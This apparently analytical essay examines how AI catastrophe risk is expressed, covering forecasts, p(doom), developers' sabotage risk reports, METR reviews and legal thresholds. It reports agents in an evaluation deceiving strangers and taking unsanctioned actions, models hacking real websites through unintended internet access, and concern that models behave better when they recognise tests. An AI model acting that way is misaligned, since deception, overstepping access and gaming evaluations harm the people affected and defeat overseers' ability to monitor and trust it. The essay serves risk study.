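An annual rate would be a worse measure. The behaviour occurred in ten runs over four days, which comes to about 900 a year, but that assumes the institute would repeat the same exercise every day without fixing anything. AISI stopped the evaluation within an hour of the alert. A rate per agent-hour would depend on how long the runs lasted. It would be one bad run per 122 agent-hours if they lasted ten hours each, and one per 1,220 if they lasted a hundred.

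Above all, the event that AISI counted was an unsanctioned action, not a catastrophe. To get an annual frequency of catastrophe, an analyst would need four numbers:

runs per year in similar conditions × chance of unsanctioned action × chance that it succeeds × chance that success is catastrophic

The exercise provides evidence mainly about the second. It provides little evidence about the third, because AISI found no real-world harm but had only ten runs. Even if the runs were independent, ten failures would be compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. AISI adds that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success, so a more capable agent might not fail.

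The incident is still important evidence because it shows that current agents can deceive strangers to further a task without being told to. A developer planning to give similar agents open internet access should treat the 21% figure for Mythos 5 as a reason for strict controls, but can't convert it into an annual risk of catastrophe.

### Stolen and published weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The risk of theft depends mostly on how long the weights exist and how well the developer guards them, so queries and agent-hours are the wrong units. If the chance of theft is 0.2% a month, for example, the chance over 18 months is 3.5%, however many people use the model. The risk continues after the developer stops selling the model, unless it deletes the weights.

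Model-months can overstate the risk for a company with several models. Four models stored for 18 months make 72 model-months, which compound to a 13% chance of at least one theft. If the models share one storage system and a single break-in would expose them all, the chance is 3.5%, the same as for one model, although the thief would get all four.

A developer can't recall published weights, and the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection once anyone can download it. The technique that Angell and colleagues use to make models unsafe works on published weights without retraining. A low risk per query for the original version therefore hardly matters when someone who has the weights wants to misuse them.

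Published weights also have no natural time horizon. The hazard may fall as defences improve and better models make the old one obsolete, or it may persist because users keep finding new ways to apply the model. The table shows how much the total risk depends on how the hazard changes after release, starting from 0.1% a month.

| Hazard after release | First 12 months | First ten years | No end date |
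|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 0.9% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Halves every five years | 1.1% | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| Never falls | 1.2% | 11.3% | Approaches 100% |

The first-year figures are almost the same, so a 12-month assessment would hardly distinguish a release whose total risk is below 2% from one that will eventually cause a catastrophe. A developer that publishes weights should therefore state the hazard at release, how fast it expects that hazard to fall, and its reasons for expecting this. The reasons are the hardest part to support, because a model can become obsolete for most customers but still be good enough for an attacker.

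## Forecasts of catastrophe by a given date

Public forecasts of AI catastrophe usually give the probability that one will happen by a certain date, from any company's models and by any route. Forecasters therefore don't have to choose an exposure unit, and they seldom mention training runs, queries or agent-hours. But two forecasts are comparable only if they refer to the same event and the same period, and most differ in at least one of these.

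### The forecasts and their events

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents their answers from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that leaves more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dead by its end. In September the institute launched a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast similar events. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) defines a catastrophe on the dashboard as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

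Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In their Delphi study, 272 experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

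Two individuals' estimates also circulate widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at "&gt;10% within the next decade" (reported in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the technology, gave a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades (reported in the Irish Examiner, *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*).

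| Forecast | Event | Horizon | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel (median) | More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI | End of 2030; 2050; 2100 | None | 0.3%; 2%; 5% |
| Expert panel (median) | As above | End of 2030; 2050; 2100 | Slow AI progress | 0.08%; 1%; 2% |
| Expert panel (median) | As above | End of 2030; 2050; 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 1%; 5%; 10% |
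| Dashboard of AI models (median) | AI kills at least 10% of people | 12 months; end of 2030; 2050; 2100 | None | 0.01%; 0.47%; 6%; 12.3% |
| Delphi study (mean) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | No new AI safeguards | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years from September 2026 | None stated | Over 10% |
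| Hinton | Human extinction | 30 years from late 2024 | None stated | 10% to 20% |

The Delphi study's 21.5% is about 70 times the panel's 0.3%, although both cover roughly the period to 2030. Most of the gap probably comes from how the event is defined, since one very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion. The panel also answered a question with a low bar, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave that a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15%, much closer to the Delphi figure than to 0.3%.

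The 21.5% refers to "dangerous capabilities", one of 24 kinds of risk in the Delphi study. The experts put 18 of them at 10% or more, so the figures add up to well over 100%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds overlap. For example, an AI that helps to make a biological weapon could count under two of them. The chance of at least one catastrophe should therefore be no lower than 21.5%, but nobody can work out from the published averages how much higher it is. Even assuming that governments and companies adopted practical safeguards, the experts put five of the risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

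Even the panel and the dashboard define the event slightly differently. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, which adds up to nearly 4% of the world's population over five years. Read literally, the panel's definition includes those deaths, so an AI disaster that killed another 6% or so would meet it, while the dashboard requires the event itself to kill 10%. Few panelists are likely to have subtracted ordinary deaths, and the difference matters less than an omission the two definitions share. An AI that took permanent control of the world but left most people alive would not meet either one, so the dashboard has a separate question about human disempowerment.

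The definition of catastrophe can change a sceptic's estimate by a larger factor than a pessimist's. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a median 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy at a tiny fraction of its present size for a million years. When asked instead for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100, the concerned group gave 32% and the sceptics gave 1%, about eight times their first figure.

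### The same forecasts per year

The hazard formula converts each forecast into an average yearly risk. If a forecast gives several dates, the rate is calculated separately for each interval. The panel's figures imply a 99.7% chance of reaching the end of 2030 without a catastrophe and a 98% chance of reaching the end of 2050 without one. If no catastrophe occurs by the end of 2030, the chance of avoiding one for the next twenty years is therefore 0.98/0.997, or 98.3%. The risk is 1.7% over that period, or 0.09% a year.

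| Forecast | Period | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, highest of 24 risks | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 4.7% |
| Hubinger's lower bound | Ten years | 1.05% |
| Hinton | 30 years | 0.35% to 0.74% |
| Expert panel | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.07% |
| Expert panel | 2031 to 2050 | 0.09% |
| Expert panel | 2051 to 2100 | 0.06% |
| Dashboard | First 12 months | 0.01% |
| Dashboard | Rest of the period to 2030 | 0.14% |
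| Dashboard | 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% |
| Dashboard | 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% |

The panel's rate hardly changes over the century. The dashboard's rate rises about fourteenfold after the first 12 months, doubles after 2030 and later halves. Such changes are a good reason not to spread a long forecast evenly over its years. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a web chart that compares AI forecasts with safety limits for other technologies, does this by treating a risk by 2100 as 75 equal yearly risks. That method would turn the dashboard's 12.3% by 2100 into 0.17% a year, about seventeen times the models' forecast for the next 12 months.

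Hubinger's 1.05% is also only an average, and he probably expects the danger to come late in the decade. The Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he called the risk from today's models low, and that he was giving his own view, not Anthropic's.

Small changes in wording can greatly alter these rates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports Hubinger's horizon correctly in the article, but the summary above it uses "this decade" instead. If the decade ends with 2030, the same 10% is spread over little more than four years, and the yearly risk becomes 2.4%, more than double the rate over Hubinger's horizon. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* puts the top of Hinton's range in its headline but gives the bottom of the range and the 30-year horizon only in the text.

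Hinton's time horizon also seems to have shortened. In September 2026 a BBC interviewer asked him whether there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone, potentially within a decade. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate". Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports from the same interview that his horizon had shrunk from 30–50 years to perhaps ten or less. A 10% risk over ten years implies about three times the yearly risk of 10% over 30 years, so anyone who followed only the percentage would have missed the change. However, Hinton was responding to somebody else's number, and he added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

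### Whose forecast is a median?

The panel's yearly rates come with another caveat, because 0.3% and 2% are medians from two questions and may not describe what any one expert believes. Suppose a panel has only three members:

| Expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | Between the two dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 10% | 9.9 points |
| B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |
| C | 1% | 2% | 1.0 points |
| Median | 0.3% | 2% | 1.0 points |

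The first two medians match the real panel's, and subtracting one from the other gives 1.7 percentage points of risk between 2031 and 2050. But the median of the experts' own figures for that period is 1.0 point, and no one on the panel gave 0.3% for the first date and 2% for the second. The yearly rates in the earlier table fairly summarize the published numbers, but they aren't the median expert's yearly rates. To get those, the institute would have to convert each person's answers and then take the median. It did compute a ratio for each respondent on a different question, the share of all catastrophic risk that comes from AI, and the median share is 67% if AI progress is rapid.

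Subtracting one mean from another does give the correct result. In the example, the mean rises from 0.5% to 4.1%, and the difference equals the mean of the last column. But expert A's estimate alone raises the mean for 2050 to twice the median. Saeri and colleagues report means and the institute reports medians, which may explain part of the gap between their figures.

A single number doesn't show how much the forecasts vary. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the panel's questions, roughly half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and roughly half from each expert's own uncertainty. The four AI models' forecasts for 2050 also range from 1.5% to 7.5%, and their median can shift noticeably when the institute replaces one model with a newer one. The institute reruns the forecasts every week, and Harford, writing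 less than two weeks after the launch, gave the 2050 figure as below 5% instead of 6%. A quotation from the dashboard should therefore give both the date the forecast was made and the date it runs to.

### Do people adjust for the horizon?

A forecaster who thinks the annual risk is small and constant should give a probability about three times as high for 30 years as for ten. Research on more familiar dangers suggests that people often respond to the size of the number and pay little attention to the period it covers.

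In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) told some participants that a single car trip carries about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of death and a 1 in 100,000 chance of disabling injury. They told others the equivalent risks over 50 years of driving, or some 40,000 trips, which were a 1% chance of death and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear seat belts more often and 78% supported compulsory protection, compared with 10% and 54% in the single-trip group. Participants may not have acted on their stated intentions.

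Later experiments found a similar effect with floods. A 1% yearly risk of flooding comes to 26% over 30 years. In *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found that people who read the risk for a long period, such as 30 years, saw more danger than people who read it for one year. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) ran six experiments on protective decisions with real money at stake. Showing participants the risk over a longer period made them more willing to pay for protection, and the effect lasted when they decided repeatedly and saw the results. However, with very long periods they became less sensitive to the size of the probability.

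If readers treat AI forecasts the same way, "0.07% a year" will worry them much less than "5% by 2100", though the two are nearly equivalent. However, the experiments studied people reading probabilities, which is a different task from producing them.

The best evidence on the people who produce these forecasts comes from a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace and colleagues asked different groups different versions of a question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

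| Wording | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it, no date | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Humans' inability to control future advanced AI causes it, no date | 10% | 19.4% |

Adding a 100-year limit left the median unchanged and lowered the mean slightly. This is a weak test, because respondents may have ignored the limit or thought that nearly all the danger falls within a century anyway. Comparing ten years with 30 would be more revealing. The result in the third row is harder to justify. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so it can't be likelier than all of them together, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a vivid cause appears able to affect the answer more than adding a 100-year limit.

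The same survey asked when AI would be able to do all human work. Respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047 when the question was worded in terms of tasks, but by 2116 when it was worded in terms of occupations. Any forecast that depends on advanced AI arriving is unstable in the same way.

The answer format can matter even more. In a test connected with its 2022 tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median was 2% when they answered in percentages and about one in 30 million when they answered "one in X" and saw examples of other rare events. People whose median shifts by a factor of 600,000 with the format don't have a stable estimate to report. Experts are presumably steadier, but the finding is a reason to distrust surveys of the public on this subject in particular.

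### "P(doom)" and its missing date

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes p(doom) as shorthand for someone's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some people mean extinction by it, and others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Scribner lists estimates of about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, all without dates. Scribner reports Amodei's 25% as the top of a range for "a catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute reports it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

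Many people leave the date out of p(doom) because they think of the arrival of superhuman AI as a single dangerous passage, in which humanity either keeps control or loses it, and they care more about the outcome than the year. That makes p(doom) a forecast about a step hazard. It also assumes that the danger ends, since a constant hazard would eventually make catastrophe almost certain. Someone who gives an undated 10% therefore believes there is a 90% chance that humanity will get through the danger for good. An undated 99.99% could express a belief in almost immediate disaster, but a hazard of 1.05% a year, the rate at Hubinger's lower bound, would also produce it after about 870 years.

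P(doom) is also often conditional on advanced AI being built, without the speaker saying so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert estimate of 80% that artificial general intelligence (AGI), on a demanding definition, will exist by 2100. If it does, the experts' median arrival year is 2050. Suppose someone with those views also believes that AGI's arrival carries a 20% chance of doom, and that doom would follow quickly. Their unconditional probability of doom is then 8% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5 × 20%) and 16% by 2100, though they might well give 20% as their p(doom). A second person who agrees about the danger but expects AGI by 2035 would give a much higher figure for 2050, and the two might mistake their disagreement about timing for one about safety.

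The panel's median forecast is five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Combining the conditional forecasts into one number requires the probability of each scenario, which the panel's published figures may not provide. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, pointed out that the question asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each scenario as the best match. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 30% of colleagues to choose "rapid", so the 30% would not be the expert's probability of rapid progress.

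### Should anyone give such numbers?

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that the newsletter AI as Normal Technology republished in October 2026, argues that forecasters have only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none works for extinction by AI. They can reason from past cases, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superhuman machine. They can deduce a probability from a trusted model of how the event happens, as astronomers partly can for asteroids, but nobody has such a model for AI. Or they can offer a personal judgement, which a policymaker has no particular reason to accept. The essay also argues that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the publication of model weights, owes them an explanation, and that citing forecasters' 10% estimate does not provide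 one.

The critics complain that a percentage looks like the output of a tested method when it is only a feeling. Hinton would probably agree, since Scribner reports that he told CNN in August that anybody who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess." The critics don't object to forecasting itself. One of the essay's authors advises the institute's expert panel and considers it extremely valuable.

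Breakthrough Journal makes a related criticism, that the debate neglects the actual paths to disaster. It cites a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, though enough to kill hundreds of millions of people or more. The same study considered it possible that AI might secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to end humanity. The journal questions why an AI able to commandeer so much industry couldn't build more warheads, and concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety. This is sensible advice about which event to forecast, and the panel and the dashboard already follow it in part by including questions about the death of 10% of humanity and about much smaller harms.

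The Forecasting Research Institute says that an AI model matched superforecasters on its benchmark of prediction questions in July 2026, which gives some basis for trusting the models behind the dashboard. But a benchmark can only score questions that resolve fairly soon, so the result is weak evidence that the models can estimate the probability of a unique event decades away. Each model also does its own research and submits a rationale with its main sources, according to the Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), so readers can at least inspect the argument.

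Reaching 2100 without an existential catastrophe would not settle the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. The sceptics gave that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group gave it 80%, so it would favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.25.

Harford suggests that smaller events offer a better test because people can observe them and they may provide some information about larger ones. The panel's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion could resolve within a few years. Forecasts about a particular route to harm are also easier to check. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That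 forecast has an event, a unit, a baseline and a condition that somebody can verify. If nothing else changed, the risk over ten years would be 14% with those AI abilities, instead of 3%.

Models of the pathway to catastrophe would come closer to meeting the critics' demand, but the method they ask for doesn't exist yet. Chin maps six catastrophic risks step by step from the first hazard to the final harm, though an analyst would still need a probability for each step. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared two leading approaches and consulted 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out the questions still to be answered.

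Officials can't avoid some judgement of the odds. A government that imposes no safeguards is acting as if the risk were low, whether or not it writes down a figure. Hinton called it "very foolish" to assume that the risk was as low as 1%, which is itself a claim about probability. The median expert on the panel puts the risk below 1% for the period to 2030. The critics are right that none of these numbers could justify setting a legal limit at 1% rather than 2%. The numbers are more useful for showing where people disagree, provided that each is given with its event, date and condition. Otherwise, a disagreement about timing or definitions can be mistaken for one about danger.

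## What AI developers and regulators state now

Companies that build frontier AI models seldom give a percentage chance of catastrophe in official documents, though forecasters do in surveys and interviews. The companies describe the danger in words, or promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Legislators define a catastrophe by deaths or dollars without specifying its probability. Nuclear regulators express their limits per unit, usually a year, but the AI companies' documents and the laws mostly give no unit.

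### From "very low" to "low"

Since 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly rated the risk that its own models might act against its intentions and so help cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) contains the first rating. The next two are in the company's *Risk Report* (February 2026) and *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026). Anthropic raised its rating in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

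| Date | Main models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

February's summary of findings and overall assessment of sabotage both use "very low" without giving a percentage or time period. The closest thing to a definition is in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to the review, Anthropic meant that its models did not pose a "significant" risk of actions that contribute "significantly" to later catastrophes, but "significant" is also undefined.

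The ratings "low" and "very low" are easy to confuse. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5, the document that describes the new model's abilities and risks. The summary had listed the alignment risk as "low", but the rating in the body of the card was "very low". Two months later, "low" became the official rating. If the ratings had been percentages, readers could have seen the size of both the error and the later change.

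The definition of the event being rated has also changed. In February, Anthropic included harm from a model's honest mistakes in high-stakes work, and its assessment covered use by other AI developers and governments. In April, it excluded honest mistakes and considered only use inside the company, because few outsiders had access to the model. It also replaced "catastrophic outcomes" with "significantly harmful outcomes", which sounds broader. A reader can't tell how much of the difference between the February and April ratings comes from the model rather than the definition.

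Anthropic gives one number, which measures the size of the harm. The company is most concerned about sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more in relative terms, for example from 10% to 15%. In that example, a 1% chance of such sabotage would add 0.05 percentage points (1% × 5 points) to the probability of catastrophe. Reading the 1% as the chance of catastrophe would overstate the added risk twentyfold.

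In February, Anthropic also applied "very low but not negligible" to two different quantities, the marginal risk from its own systems and the absolute risk if every AI developer had similar models and practices. With five such developers, the absolute risk could be up to five times the marginal risk. The phrase must therefore cover a fairly wide range, or Anthropic must think both quantities fall well inside the range it covers.

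The same report rates three other dangers. It puts the risk from automated research at "very low", from known chemical and biological weapons at "very low but not negligible", and from novel ones at "low", with substantial uncertainty. Readers cannot add the report's four verbal ratings to get a total risk, whereas four risks of 0.1% would total about 0.4%.

### A total over named models

In August Anthropic defined the misalignment risk more formally, as the total expected harm from misaligned computations by the models covered, after safeguards. A computation counts as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic sets for the model, and if it could affect the model's output. The company divides the risk into three kinds and treats each as a product:

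risk = Σ (probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × fraction of harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

Anthropic gives the values of the formula's terms in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". The numbers below are invented to show what the formula would produce. They measure harm as a share of one global catastrophe.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Harm if it exists | Fraction not prevented | Expected harm |
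|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.01% | 20% | 0.002% |
| Unknown, in most situations | 0.1% | 20% | 50% | 0.010% |
| Unknown, in particular situations | 5% | 1% | 20% | 0.010% |
| Total | | | | 0.022% |

Raising the second probability from 0.1% to 1% would raise the total fivefold, to 0.112%, although many people would call either value "very unlikely". Official uses of that phrase also differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses it for anything up to 10%, and US intelligence analysts use it for 5% to 20%.

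The total is an amount of harm, not a probability, so it could mean a 0.022% chance of a global catastrophe or a 2.2% chance of a disaster one-hundredth as bad.

It isn't a yearly rate either, because the sum covers the computations of certain models rather than a fixed period. In the example, 0.022% would come to 0.044% a year if the models stayed in use for six months, or 0.011% a year if they stayed in use for two years. Longer use wouldn't change the probability that a model is misaligned, since every copy shares the same weights, but it would give a misaligned model more chances to do harm. The middle term in the formula therefore depends on an assumption about how long the models stay in use.

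The reporting schedule does not set a time period for risk estimates either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires a risk report every three to six months, covering models and actions as of a stated date. That date determines which models the company assesses, but not the period over which their risk accumulates. Adding the totals from two successive reports would count some of the risk twice, because a model that stays in service can appear in both.

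The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the definition as an accounting identity but doesn't know how to compute the sum or what to do with it. He also disputes one of its terms. Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that safeguards would limit the harm from an unknown misalignment that appears in most situations. thezvi replies that such a misalignment could remain unknown only if the safeguards had failed to detect it, so they probably wouldn't limit the harm. The objection is good because the fraction of harm that safeguards fail to prevent has to be estimated for a world where the misalignment exists and nobody has noticed it, which means the monitoring is already working badly. In the example, raising the fraction from 50% to 100% would raise the total by almost half.

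In a later system card, Anthropic attributes the move from "very low" to "low" to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the change needn't mean that it found its models more dangerous. According to thezvi's account of the August report, the company's arguments still implied a very low risk from the dangers it had analysed, but it chose "low" out of caution. One source of doubt was the company's monitoring. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations, and hacked real websites in three incidents, before a retrospective review uncovered this.

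A probability would include doubt about Anthropic's arguments from the start. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the arguments are sound and 5% if they aren't. If the chance that they are unsound rises from 1% to 5%, the overall risk rises from 0.15% to 0.35%, even if the models haven't changed. A verbal rating of "low" could mean that the company had become less sure of its arguments, or that it was as confident as before but had found a riskier model.

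### What METR's reviews found

METR has reviewed several of these assessments and has generally agreed with the ratings but criticised the arguments for them. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was most concerned that the model might recognise tests and behave better in them. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more.

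METR would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. At the usual 95% confidence level, five weeks without a catastrophe can't rule out a 45% weekly chance of one, so the absence of catastrophes alone proves almost nothing. The absence of smaller incidents is better evidence, because a model prone to sabotage would probably have been caught in some lesser act first. But a clean public record is weaker evidence about use inside Anthropic, where the model has more access and outsiders can't see what it does. Anthropic expects a substantial part of the danger to come from that internal use.

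The rating for automated research had weaker support, resting mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field of research.

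This scrutiny was useful, but the two organisations agreed on the phrase "very low" without agreeing on a number. If Anthropic meant 1% and METR meant 0.01%, they could agree in a review without anyone noticing that their estimates differed a hundredfold.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the danger between 16 February and 16 March 2026 from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. A window like this could serve as an exposure period if assessors stated the probability that something went wrong within it. They would still have to decide whether to count harm that began in the window but became visible later, such as sabotage of a model then in training.

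### Thresholds for what a model can do

Most developers base their commitments on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood of a given harm. One capability threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Another covers AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers.

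Anthropic uses numbers in these definitions. AI counts as replacing the researchers only if it costs no more than about five times as much as they do. An alternative test is whether AI progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest progress sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. But the safety standards that apply beyond the thresholds are stated in words. A developer should make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. If the yearly chance of an attack rose from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, one assessor could call the increase significant because the chance doubled, while another could dismiss it because the chance rose by only 0.01 percentage points.

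OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level if it could significantly increase existing dangers of that size, and "Critical" if it could create new kinds of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at either level, and also during development if the model is "Critical". The levels therefore distinguish exposure during training from exposure after release, but the framework sets no maximum probability or time period for either.

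A threshold can also hide how sure a company is that its model has crossed it. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI placed the model at that level in September. Acting before the evidence is conclusive is prudent, but "cannot rule out" could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance that the model has those abilities.

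OpenAI's September 2026 statement on safety cases for training focuses on the training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The run is a natural unit for such an argument, but "safe enough" still needs a limit, and the yearly risk would also depend on the number of runs.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The September 2025 version describes some of these levels by the additional expected harm a model would cause. This is closer to a risk threshold, but expected harm is normally an amount per period, and the framework gives neither.

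*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded AI companies' safety frameworks in 2025 against practices from industries like aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%, partly because vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would have scored 54%, so developers could avoid some of the vagueness with methods already in use.

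### What legislators count as a catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a much lower severity threshold than the companies do. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

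The law uses the word "material" instead of a probability. It doesn't specify whether a 0.1% chance is material, or whether the chance refers to a year, a model or the model's whole period of use. Analysts also can't add up harm across incidents, because the law counts only harm from a "single incident". Ten separate incidents with 40 deaths each would not qualify, though together they would kill 400 people.

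The periods SB 53 sets are for paperwork. For example, large developers must normally send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, but this schedule doesn't determine the period over which the risk is assessed. The law also leaves developers to define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

In its risk reports, Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It doesn't use California's statutory definition there, and deals with it in separate documents. A "very low" catastrophic risk in an Anthropic report therefore gives a Californian official little information about the chance of an incident that kills 60 people.

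New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Lowering a threshold from 100 casualties to 50 can bring many more incidents within a law, but it doesn't limit how often they may happen.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a probability. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each major risk, though, as Ziosi and colleagues reported, they may express these estimates as a score or a matrix. They must also define their own "systemic risk tiers", mainly in terms of model capabilities, and explain which tiers they consider acceptable. They may add risk estimates to the tiers. Two companies could therefore comply while accepting very different chances of the same disaster.

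The code requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. This forecast of capability is useful to a regulator who needs time to prepare. To forecast catastrophe, the company would also have to estimate the danger at the next tier and how long that danger would last.

### Words or numbers

Developers reasonably prefer capability thresholds because a company can test whether a model gives useful advice on growing a virus, but can't test how many people will try to misuse that advice next year. Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds the more principled basis for decisions because they concern the harm itself, but thought risk estimates were too unreliable to be the main basis. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

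In an invented example, ten groups a year attempt a biological attack, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success without AI. The expected number of successes is 0.001 a year. If society will accept at most another 0.001 a year because of AI, a model may at most double each group's chance. Doubling then becomes the capability threshold, and testers can look for it in experiments with volunteers.

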